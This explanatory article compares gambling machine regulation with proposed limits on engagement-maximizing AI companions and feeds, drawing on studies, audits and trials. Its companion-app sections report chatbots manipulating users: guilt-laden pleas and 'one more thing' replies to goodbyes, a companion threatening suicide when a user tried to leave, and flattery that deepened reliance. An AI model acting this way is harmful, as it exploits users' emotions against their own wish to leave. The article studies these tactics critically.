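# What gambling machine regulation shows about limiting addictive AI in a democracy

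## Gambling machines, engagement-maximizing AI and what counts as a democratic limit

A gambling machine is an electronic device that takes repeated bets on random outcomes. Australians call it a poker machine or pokie, Americans a slot machine, and the British often a fruit machine. Many elected governments license and tax these machines and try to limit the harm they do. That record bears on whether elected governments can use means acceptable in a liberal democracy to restrain newer products designed to be hard to stop using. These products are AI systems, chiefly companion chatbots and recommendation feeds, that companies tune to bring people back and keep them there.

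Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI companions. They had shown little interest in doing so, according to Pataranutaporn and Mahari's *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, which warned that AI companions might harm people by seduction. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots, three already in force and nine due to take effect in 2027. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would require providers of AI companions that minors can reach to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) raises two hard questions that the proposal leaves open, and gambling regulators have faced versions of both. One is where to draw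 the line between enjoying a product and depending on it. The other is how a company can check in advance for damage that might take months or years to show.

### How a gambling machine takes money

A modern gambling machine is a computer, even when its cabinet and screen imitate the spinning reels of older mechanical machines. The player chooses a stake, the amount bet on one spin or game, and presses a button. As the Australian Institute of Family Studies explains in *How electronic gambling machines work*, the computer then takes the numbers its random number generator is producing at that instant. It matches them to positions on a "reel map", the list of symbols on each virtual reel, and looks up the resulting line of symbols in a "pay table" of prizes, where three kings might pay five credits. The reels on the screen only display the result the computer has already drawn.

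Together the reel map and the pay table determine the return to player, the share of all stakes that a game pays back on average over the long run. The long run can mean years of continuous play. Dolphin Treasure, an older game that many Australian venues still offer, has four reels of 30 symbols and one of 44, which makes 35,640,000 possible outcomes. At one spin every five seconds, a player would need 5.6 years without a pause to make that many spins, and would almost certainly still miss some outcomes. The player would need about 24.7 million spins, or 3.9 years of continuous play, for an even chance of hitting the top prize.

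Most Australian jurisdictions require gambling machines in pubs and clubs to return at least 85% to players, and South Australia requires 87.5%. Britain sets no minimum, according to *Return to player*, a guide from its regulator, the Gambling Commission, but every machine must show its percentage. Britain also permits "compensated" machines, which vary the chance of a prize according to earlier results, whereas earlier results have no effect on a purely random machine.

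Subtracting the return from one gives the price of a bet, which casinos call the house edge. The expected loss follows from it:

Expected loss per hour = stake × spins per hour × (1 − return to player)

Manitoba Liquor & Lotteries, a public gambling operator in Canada, shows its customers the same multiplication to help them budget, and Know Your Odds, a Tasmanian information site, uses it in its loss calculators. A player who bets £1 every 2.5 seconds on a machine with a 92% return makes 1,440 spins in an hour. The player stakes £1,440, gets back about £1,325 in prizes and loses about £115.

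Most of the £1,440 is winnings staked again, so the player does not need to bring that much. A machine with an 85% return keeps an average of 15% of every bet, including bets made with winnings. Many players overlook this and expect to go home with 85% of their cash. At $1 a spin and five seconds between spins, $10 lasts between five and six minutes if the game pays exactly its average return.

The Productivity Commission, an advisory body of the Australian government, simulated a game called Black Rhino for players who started with $30 and bet $1.50 every five seconds. The money lasted 13 minutes and 4 seconds on average, but the median was under 4 minutes, because a few lucky players lasted much longer and pulled the average up. A study of a new rule can miss this kind of split if it reports only average losses and session lengths.

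A government can regulate each term in the formula. The Gambling Commission's *National Strategic Assessment 2020* (2020) identifies the same three (stake, speed of play and return to player) as what determines the intensity of play. In the £115 example, halving the stake to 50p, slowing the game to one spin every five seconds or raising the return to 96% would each cut the expected loss to about £58 an hour, provided the player changed nothing else. But players may well stay longer, bet on more lines or move to another machine, so the arithmetic gives only a rough first estimate of a rule's effect.

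Hours played are a fourth quantity, and they multiply all the others. The Gambling Commission found that on category B3 machines, a common type in British venues, 33% of sessions with losses above £200 lasted more than an hour. The share was 69% for losses above £500 and 96% for losses above £1,000. Part of this is because a machine with a low maximum stake can take £1,000 only slowly. But the link between losses and duration explains why the industry cares about how long people play. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who spent nearly two decades interviewing gambling addicts and game designers in the United States, reports in Risk&Regulation (2013) that the industry calls this "time on device".

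Raising prices, as governments do for tobacco and alcohol, seems to work poorly for gambling machines. The Productivity Commission found limited evidence in 1999, but concluded that demand for the machines probably responds little to price because players have little price information and few substitutes. The Australian Institute of Family Studies adds that people keep playing machines even in casinos where table games may cost a tenth as much. This may be one reason gambling regulators have relied so heavily on direct limits.

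### What engagement-maximizing AI is

Engagement-maximizing AI means an AI product tuned, by training or by product decisions, to increase time spent, return visits or spending. The definition depends on what the product is tuned to do, whatever technology it uses. A language model meets the definition if a company tunes it to get people to send one more message, but not if the company tunes the same model to finish a coding task quickly.

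Recommendation feeds are the older case of engagement-maximizing AI. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical feed works. The platform removes posts that break its rules, then picks a manageable set of candidates from what may be billions of items. It scores each candidate for this user at this moment, then adjusts the order to avoid repetition. In the traditional design, the score is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that the user will click, like, share or keep watching, and the company chooses the weights. A company that puts most of the weight on such actions has built an engagement-maximizing feed. Platforms funded by advertising have a clear motive to do this, because more time on the platform means more advertisements seen and more data for targeting them.

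The same experts say TikTok's two key metrics are retention and time spent. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Meta (2025) told investors that its recommendation systems had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads by 10% in the third quarter of 2025.

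Moehring and colleagues are careful not to equate more engagement with harm. Writing a long comment or filling in a survey usually reflects a considered preference, while scrolling for an hour may reflect an impulse that the user later regrets. They propose that platforms aim for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match what people want for themselves on reflection, and they think some engagement data can help predict it.

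AI companions are chatbots designed for a continuing emotional or social relationship with the user. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) defines them by their capabilities, as systems that give human-like responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across many interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, narrow video-game characters and simple voice assistants.

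*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a company tunes such a product. The team at Meta built the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of improving user engagement. A training algorithm cannot optimize engagement directly, because engagement shows up only in what people do later. So the team had annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one, and trained a reward model to predict those choices. They also used models that predicted real users' behaviour, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes, to help select training examples. The team then trained the chatbot to favour replies that scored well, released it to a random group of users for a week and compared them with a control group.

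The team tracked two outcomes. "Engagement breadth" averages how often users engaged at all during the week, and "engagement depth" is the average total engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch beat the version before them, and the largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The reward model scored the remaining version's replies much higher than those of the previous version, yet real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. After that, the team set a ceiling on how hard it would push the score. A week-long rise in use is good evidence of what the company was tuning for, but it is only weak evidence of dependency, and none of these results show that anyone was worse off.

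The first difficulty in comparing feeds and AI companions with gambling machines is measuring what users lose. Anyone with the reel map and pay table can work out what an hour on a slot machine costs on average, but there is no equivalent calculation for a feed or a companion. Users may pay a subscription, but critics worry about losses of time, sleep, attention or relationships, which vary from person to person. A government that wanted to cap the "stake" on a chatbot would first have to define which of these losses it meant.

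### How researchers measure problem gambling

Problem gambling is gambling that causes serious harm or loss of control. British surveys measure it with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), nine questions about behaviour and its consequences. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more out of 27 counts as problem gambling. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* reported these results for 2025.

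| PGSI score | Category | Share of all adults | Share of those who gambled in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Low risk | 7.8% | 13.2% |
| 3–7 | Moderate risk | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 8–27 | Problem gambling | 2.4% | 4.0% |

The bottom row corresponds to about 1.3 million adults, but that estimate also depends a good deal on how surveyors ask. According to SBC News (2026), the Health Survey for England put problem gambling at 1% of adults in 2024, while the Gambling Commission's survey put it at 2.7%, although both used the PGSI. The surveys cover slightly different territory, but that cannot explain so wide a gap. According to research for the commission, a good part of the gap arises because people admit to less in front of an interviewer. This favours the higher figure but leaves some of the gap unexplained.

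The Gambling Commission's survey is hard to use for judging whether a policy worked. The Commission warns against comparing the current survey with any from before 2023, because the method changed, so it can't be used to measure how problem gambling changed after earlier reforms such as the British stake cut of 2019. Even between 2024 and 2025, problem gambling may not have fallen. The estimate dropped from 2.7% to 2.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for 2025 runs from 1.9% to 2.8%.

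Rates by product need the same caution. In the Health Survey for England for 2018, 12.7% of people who played machines in betting shops were problem gamblers, compared with 5.1% of those who played slot machines. The betting-shop machines may have been more dangerous, people with gambling problems may have sought them out, or both, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. Counts of people in treatment miss many of those with a PGSI score of 8 or more, since only 47.3% of them had sought any support. The PGSI also doesn't measure the effects on gamblers' families. Among people close to someone who gambles, 4.8% reported at least one severe consequence for themselves, most often the breakdown of a relationship.

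Falling gambling revenue does not prove that harm is falling, because losses are so unevenly spread. This limits its use as an alternative to such blunt surveys, even though governments record gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings paid out) precisely and often. Schüll cites government-commissioned studies from the United States, Canada and Australia in which problem gamblers supplied between 30% and 60% of slot machine revenue. Suppose the share is 40%. A rule that leads everyone else to play half as much would cut revenue by 30%, even if problem gamblers lost as much as before. Harm can also fall while revenue holds steady, if a rule reduces the losses of the heaviest losers but casual players spend more.

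Falling revenue is also hard to interpret because of displacement, in which use moves from a restricted product to another product, venue or supplier. If players switch to an online casino, machine revenue falls but their losses continue. A fall in revenue is still some evidence of reduced harm, particularly as some research finds harm among moderate spenders as well as heavy ones. The evidence is stronger when combined with data on the heaviest losers, data on other kinds of gambling, and surveys whose method has not changed.

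### A working test for a democratic limit

A free society should reject some limits even if they work. Under the legal principle of proportionality, a state may restrict a freedom only if the restriction has a legitimate aim, actually serves that aim, goes no further than necessary, and has benefits that justify the burden. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union apply versions of this principle. The test below is this reference's own attempt to turn it into questions about products that are hard to stop using, and no court uses the test in this form.

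1. Did a legislature adopt the limit by law, and can people challenge it in court?
2. Does the limit bind suppliers more than users?
3. Is it neutral between viewpoints?
4. Does it collect only the data it needs, and keep them from other uses by the state?
5. Can voters reverse it?

In this section, a limit is called authoritarian if it fails on any of the questions asked here. It fails outright if courts cannot review it, if it favours some opinions over others, or if voters have no way to change it. The burden on users and the collection of data are matters of degree, so a limit fails on either of these if a lighter one would protect people about as well. The label applies to the measure rather than the country. A democracy can therefore adopt an authoritarian measure, and China's limits on gaming time still have to be assessed on each question, even though China is a one-party state.

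The preference for binding suppliers depends partly on where addiction comes from, which is disputed. The American Gaming Association, which lobbies for the industry, holds that addiction comes from people and not from machines. If that were entirely true, design rules would burden every player to protect a few, and it would be better to help individuals. Schüll replies that the same industry spends heavily on design to change how customers behave, and quotes a slot machine designer who said the best customers "want to be totally absorbed". Both can be partly right, since people differ in how vulnerable they are and products differ in how much they exploit that vulnerability. But only the supplier can change the product, and regulating suppliers doesn't require keeping records of anyone's habits.

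The test can be applied to California's companion chatbot law. The legislature passed the law and can repeal it. It regulates operators, who must, for example, remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must also send the state annual reports, which cannot include personal information about users. People injured by a violation can sue the operator, and if a court strikes down one provision, the rest can remain in force. Only the viewpoint question takes some thought, because operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. This requirement restricts a kind of content without taking a side in public debate, so it probably passes.

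A measure that easily qualifies as a democratic limit on gambling machines may not qualify when a government applies it to AI. Chatbots produce language and feeds select it, so rules for either can turn into rules about what people may read or say. Slot machines hardly raise this problem, because a spin expresses no opinion. AI records can also be more revealing. A card that records someone's bets reveals a good deal about that person, but a log of their conversations with an AI companion could reveal far more.

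The test does not measure whether a policy works well enough to be worth having. It is also based on the assumption that some paternalism is acceptable in a democracy, and is meant to separate that kind from the rest. It will therefore not satisfy someone who thinks adults should be free to lose their money or their evenings however they like. For that person, a compulsory loss limit is wrong even if a parliament passed it, the courts upheld it and the data stayed private.

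### Four tools and two obstacles

Governments that keep gambling machines legal have relied mainly on four tools. Design rules govern how a game runs, including its speed and what it may present as a win. Stake limits cap the bet on each spin. In April 2019, Britain cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, which offered roulette in betting shops, from £100 to £2. Precommitment has players set a limit on money or time before they start. It can be voluntary or mandatory, and it usually depends on carded play, which requires a registered card or account. The most drastic tool is to remove machines from certain venues or from a whole country.

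All four threaten somebody's income, so lobbying is the first obstacle. According to Schüll, machines bring in more than three quarters of gambling revenue in the United States. The Australian Institute of Family Studies put their share in Australia at 62%, or over $14 billion a year in players' losses. Governments take a cut of that money, which gives them a stake in the business they regulate. The head of Pennsylvania's state gaming laboratory described relations with manufacturers as "very symbiotic". A veteran designer told Schüll that serious regulation would never come to the United States because the tax base was too large and the lobby too strong.

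The second obstacle is circumvention, which begins once a rule exists. The same designer predicted that if regulators left a loophole, "guys like us will drive a truck through it". Manufacturers can build games that meet the letter of a standard, operators can switch to machines in a different legal category, and players can borrow a card or open an account with a foreign website.

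## Design features that prolong use, in gambling machines and in AI products

Many rules for gambling machines target particular game features, so it matters which features keep people playing. The experimental evidence is much stronger for some features than for others. AI companions have features that seem to have a similar effect, and researchers have begun to test those too, in a few cases with larger samples than gambling studies usually have.

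### Six features of gambling machines

Fast play gives a player more bets in an hour and less time to think between them. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviewed 11 studies and found that players generally preferred faster games and thought them more exciting. The effects on behavior were less consistent. In a Danish laboratory experiment, 15 pathological gamblers (an older clinical term for people with severe gambling problems) and 15 people without a gambling problem played a commercial machine with games lasting either two or three seconds. At two seconds, nine of the pathological gamblers kept going until the researchers told them to stop, compared with one of the others. But the pathological gamblers also played for longer than the others at three seconds, so the result is better evidence about who struggles to stop than about the effect of speed.

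In a much larger experiment, with 779 gamblers in real Australian venues, slowing games from 3.5 to 5 seconds made no significant difference to the number of bets, time spent or money lost. Limiting the maximum bet to $1 did reduce losses. The slower speed would have cut the number of bets by 30% if players had been betting as fast as the machine let them, so perhaps they were not betting that fast to begin with. In an earlier experiment in a British arcade, regular gamblers averaged eight bets a minute, or one every 7.5 seconds. A much longer delay may work better. In a very small Spanish study, ten people in treatment for gambling problems played an average of 56 games when the result appeared after two seconds, and 39 when it took ten. People also bet faster after a loss than after a win, according to *Winning and losing in online gambling*, which uses data from real gamblers.

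Unpredictable rewards are basic to any gambling machine. On a purely random machine, the next bet might always win, and a run of losses gives the player no information about when to stop. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) describes an experiment in which three pigeons chose between a gamble and an option that never lost. All three favoured the gamble, though three pigeons are weak evidence about people. There is clearer evidence that wins excite people. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* cites experiments in which wins raised players' skin conductance, a measure of arousal, more than losses did, and larger wins raised it more. These findings do not show how much longer the excitement keeps anyone playing.

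Losses disguised as wins became common when machines began letting players bet on many lines at once. In an example from *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, a player bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost five cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a real win. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies, 11 of which covered disguised losses. In general, the more disguised losses players experienced, the more they overestimated their winnings.

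Sound seems to cause much of this. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, had people play a realistic simulator both with the usual celebration after disguised losses and with a negative sound instead. Slot machine players tend to pause after a win before betting again. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses were more like their pauses after ordinary losses. This is fairly good evidence that the celebration misleads players, but it does not show that the celebration makes them lose more over an evening.

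The evidence that near misses keep people gambling is weaker than researchers often assume. A near miss is a loss that resembles a win, such as two cherries and a lemon where three cherries would pay. Designers can make near misses more common than they would be by chance by weighting the reel map so that the reels often stop right beside a jackpot symbol. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost winning encourages people to play on, at no cost to the machine's owner. Researchers still often treat this as settled. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, for example, describes near misses as keeping people playing when they make up 30% of spins.

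That figure comes from an experiment in which people played a simulated slot machine for money, with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. The researchers then removed all wins and near misses and counted how many more bets people made. The three groups averaged 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 bets, respectively. Pisklak and colleagues point out that a few very persistent players may have raised the 30% group's average, and that a later attempt to replicate the result mostly failed. They found a worse flaw in another well-known experiment, which placed a near miss before every win. A near miss in that game meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, whereas near misses on a normal slot machine don't help predict wins.

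Pisklak and colleagues ran more tightly controlled tests, first on pigeons and then on people, and found that near misses did not make either more persistent. An analysis of 36 people playing electronic roulette in a real casino also found that near misses had no effect on time spent or bets placed. However, Barton and colleagues found large skin conductance responses to near misses in 10 of 11 studies, and in several studies players said that near misses made them want to continue. The evidence on whether near misses actually make people continue is poor.

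Autoplay starts the next spin without a button press, so a player has to act to stop. Easy access to cash, for instance through a cash machine near the gaming room, removes another stopping point, because a player who runs out of money does not have to leave. The case against these two features rests more on this reasoning than on laboratory experiments. The closest evidence in Harris and Griffiths is that problem gamblers persisted no longer than other people did when researchers made the problem gamblers wait five seconds between bets. It is unclear whether the wait gave them time to reflect or just made the game dull, but either way autoplay would tend to have the opposite effect.

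### What the industry was trying to do

Most of these experiments tested one feature at a time on a few dozen people. Schüll's fieldwork among designers and addicts helps to supplement them, because the two groups' accounts are consistent. The designers wanted more "time on device", and the addicts often said they played less to win than to stay absorbed and free of their other worries.

Fieldwork like Schüll's is good evidence of what designers intend, because they repeatedly said in interviews that they wanted longer sessions. It can also show how features combine, which an experiment on reel speed alone would miss. But it cannot show how common the addicts' experience is, because Schüll sought out people with serious problems, and it cannot show how much of that experience any single feature causes. Designers may also exaggerate their power over customers, since that power is what they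 sell.

Longer time on device is not always bad for the player. A machine with a higher return to player makes $30 last longer, which many customers want. Longer play becomes harmful when people cannot stop when they mean to, or lose more than they can afford. A rise in time spent with an AI companion can likewise be good or bad for the user.

### How companion apps hold on to their users

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited the November 2025 versions of five widely used companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). In each app, one researcher followed a script of signing up, exploring the free version, then buying in-app currency and a subscription. At least two team members marked each recording for "dark patterns", interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. The counts for the team's three categories total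 276. Many of the patterns involved money, such as missing price information or a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X".

Other features gave people reasons to return. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for their first visit each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it to them for turning on notifications. All three had levels that measured the user's "relationship" with a character and unlocked features such as greater intimacy.

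The apps often asked for payment just as a user became interested. Paradot told users it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade offer when they clicked to see them. HiWaifu advertised some features as free but charged for them beyond a limit stated in the small print. It also played a full-screen video advertisement whenever a user opened a chat. All five apps used in-app currencies, which make it harder for users to track how much real money they spend. The comparison with gambling is literal in the case of Linky, which contained slot-machine minigames and let users spend its currency on random card draws.

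The audit covers only what a new user meets in a short time, on apps that change often, and a count of designs cannot show how users responded to them. There is experimental evidence for one design, the message that discourages a user from leaving. Some people say goodbye before ending a chat with an AI companion, which gives the app a chance to send one. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps replied to these goodbyes. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so companion chatbots can evidently work without such messages.

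The team then built its own AI companion and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. The companion answered each goodbye with one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Promise of "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 |
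| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea not to leave a companion that needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Each of the five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one, and because the replies were assigned at random, they caused the difference. Some people stayed out of curiosity and others wrote back in annoyance, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Even the most effective reply, however, added less than two minutes on average, in a single chat with a bot that participants had just met. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that such tactics also made people more inclined to abandon an app, which gives companies some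 reason of their own to drop the tactics.

The plea in the bottom row is an example of simulated need. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that such messages exploit people's urge to care for others, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and seems to neglect someone in distress. This is plausible, but the experiment gives it little support so far, since the plea was the least effective of the five tactics and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. De Freitas predicts a stronger effect in people who are already attached to their companion, which the experiment could not test because participants chatted with an unfamiliar companion for only 15 minutes.

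*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, most of whom also shared extracts from their chats. One participant's companion repeatedly asked her whether she really loved it. Another participant received phone notifications asking why she was with someone else while she was visiting her boyfriend's city. When a third wanted to end the relationship, the companion produced a suicide threat. She knew the companion was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying again.

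Gentler forms of flattery came up often in these interviews. One participant told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It assured her that backing away was "a very smart thing to do", and she came to trust its judgement more and ask for it more often. Participants also felt closer to companions that remembered small details about them. The interviews show that such exchanges happen and how they feel to users, but not how common they are, because Chen and Hiniker recruited volunteers online, some of them because they had posted about their relationships. A randomized trial led to a rather different conclusion about memory.

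### Randomized trials of dependence and loneliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activations to produce five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In their main trial, they randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal or political topics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

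On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet the people who talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, a pattern that also appears in research on addiction.

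About 23% of participants individually showed that pattern. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, an estimated one additional person would develop it, although the statistical evidence for this figure is modest. For warm versions discussing personal topics, compared with cold versions discussing politics, the estimate was one in 11. This is probably the best evidence so far that a design choice in a chatbot can cause something like dependence. Still, the pattern is a statistical profile, and no clinician diagnosed anyone. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

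Memory mostly made no difference, even though participants clearly noticed when their model had it. People whose model could not access earlier chats still found the warm versions more personalized than the cold ones. So the interviewees who credited their companion's memory may partly have been responding to its warmth. Memory may also matter more over a year than over a month.

Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and fell with the warmest, which people found less appealing. This pattern looks unlike drug addiction, where a larger dose usually means more dependence. But the fall offers little reassurance, because the typical model released in 2025 was already closer to the moderately warm version than to any other. Because participants followed a schedule, the trial did not test whether a warm companion makes people spend more time with it, which is an important gap for the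 comparison with gambling.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI that offers some evidence on whether design features prolong use. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open topics. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. Talking may simply take longer than typing, so comparing the two voices is a fairer test of engaging design, and that difference was about 11%. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that participants received $100 for completing the study, and unpaid users might behave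 differently.

In the trial's best-known finding, people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because nobody was randomly assigned to heavy use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, but someone whose month went badly for other reasons might well have used the chatbot more. In the randomized comparisons, at equal levels of use, people assigned to either voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, but these advantages faded among heavier users. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

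### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Some users are sure that they are addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about people's own addictive use of chatbots. In the largest group, 125 entries, people had become immersed in role-play with fictional characters. In another 86 they treated a chatbot as a real friend or partner, and in 13 they could not stop asking it questions. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, 32% conflict with other parts of life, and 23% failed attempts to cut down. One user objected to the message Character.AI showed people deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared".

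*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extracted 8,207 interactions with AI companions from 248,830 Reddit posts. Signs of disrupted daily life appeared more often with companions that acted as coaches or guardians than with romantic ones, which is surprising because so much of the public worry is about romance. Both studies depend on what people chose to post, and Shen and colleagues searched specifically for posts about addiction, so neither can establish how common the problem is or whether chatbots caused it.

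Critics think "addiction" is the wrong word for heavy chatbot use. Shen and colleagues summarize their case: there is too little evidence that heavy users suffer serious consequences or lose the ability to function, and the label risks treating ordinary behaviour as a disease. The amount of use is a poor guide by itself. Fang and colleagues cite research on video games in which intensely involved players did better than lonely people who played casually. Several items on the usual checklist, such as thinking about an activity constantly and feeling better while doing it, would also fit someone who has just fallen in love or taken up the violin.

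Shen and colleagues reply that the posts they studied do describe the consequences the critics say are missing, including neglected schoolwork and repeated failures to quit. They add that the International Classification of Diseases already recognizes gaming disorder. The posts are good evidence that such cases exist, but they do not establish a new disorder, because the posters diagnosed themselves. Much regulation may not need the label of addiction. In the farewell experiment, certain messages kept people in conversations they had said they wanted to leave, and one can object to those messages without calling the users addicted. The label matters more when a government wants to restrict users themselves, since it should then have to show that the harm is serious.

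### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Gambling machines, feeds and AI companions all run on short cycles (a spin, a video, or a message and its reply) that a user can repeat immediately. None has an obvious end, although a gambler eventually runs out of money. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint among the traits that might make companions harmful, but it proposes hypotheses and does not test them.

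Both industries also measure users' behaviour and tune their products to it. Slot machine designers did this to increase time on device, and Meta did it with its AI characters. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a popular companion chatbot, explicitly optimized it for engagement.

In the studies that Schüll cites, problem gamblers supplied a large share of slot machine revenue. It is less clear whether AI companies depend as much on their heaviest users. The closest evidence is about time spent rather than revenue, and it is much weaker. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average participant used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 27.7 minutes, but the participants were paid volunteers with a daily task.

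Heavy use of a chatbot may not be profitable for the company that runs it. A spin costs a slot machine operator almost nothing, but every chatbot reply uses computing power, so a heavy user on a flat subscription could earn the company less than a light one. Companies that sell advertising or in-app currency have a stronger motive to prolong use. A regulator would probably have to see companies' accounts to find out how much of their income comes from the heaviest users.

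Users of AI companions also differ from gamblers in that they mainly spend time rather than money, and whether that time is a loss depends on what else they would have done with it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that for the general population, the main risk may be that chatbots crowd out healthier activities, although they accept that chatbots can harm vulnerable users more directly.

AI companions also help some people. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness for a while, about as well as talking to a human stranger did. In one study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. In another experiment, however, people who texted daily with a randomly chosen peer became less lonely than people who texted with a chatbot. A strict limit on gambling machines takes away some entertainment, but a strict limit on companions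 could take away more from people who have few alternatives.

AI companions are also harder to certify than slot machines. A laboratory can check a slot machine's reel map and pay table once, because the same mathematics apply to every player. A companion writes each reply in response to what the user has written, and the company may replace the underlying model next month. De Freitas and colleagues needed 200 conversations per app to estimate how often one kind of message appeared, and an update could make their figures obsolete. Rules for companions would therefore have to require repeated testing. However, a company can remove a manipulative farewell from every user's phone with one update, while altering slot machines can mean new software or hardware in every venue.

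An AI companion's output is also speech, so a rule against manipulative farewells requires someone to decide which sentences are manipulative. This may be fairly easy in clear cases, since the two people who classified the replies in the farewell audit almost always agreed. However, both had co-written the paper and were using categories they had devised. A company's lawyers would agree less readily, particularly where free-speech law supports them.

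## Rules on how games are designed

A design rule limits what a game may do and requires no action from the player. Regulators usually enforce design rules in three stages. First, they write a technical standard precise enough to test. Independent laboratories then test each new game against it before release, and auditors later check that companies still follow it when they change their games.

In Britain, the standards for online gambling bind both the companies that run gambling websites and those that write the software. The newest standards, listed in the Gambling Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025*, include a minimum of five seconds between the start of one casino game and the start of the next, which a tester can check with a stopwatch. Developers keep some freedom, because a game can show its result sooner as long as the player cannot start another until the five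 seconds have passed.

Other standards need more judgement. A tester who checks that a game does not celebrate losses has to decide whether a sound is cheerful enough to count as a celebration. The Gambling Commission's *Online games design and reverse withdrawals*, its 2021 decision on slots, also made companies responsible for designing games consistent with the aim of less intense play. That gives the regulator an argument against a game that meets the wording of a standard but defeats its purpose.

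### Britain's 2021 rules for online slots

The most thoroughly documented design rules are the ones that Britain applied to online slots by the end of October 2021. The Commission chose slots partly because they had the highest average losses per player of any online gambling product. The main requirements were:

- a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin
- no autoplay
- no "turbo" or "slam stop" features, which bring the result forward
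- no celebration of a payout that is no larger than the stake
- no split screens or other features for playing several slots at once
- a display of the player's net spending and time in the session

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compared the six months before the changes with the six months after, using data from a sample of gambling companies and from a quarterly online survey.

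| Company data | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Slots sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
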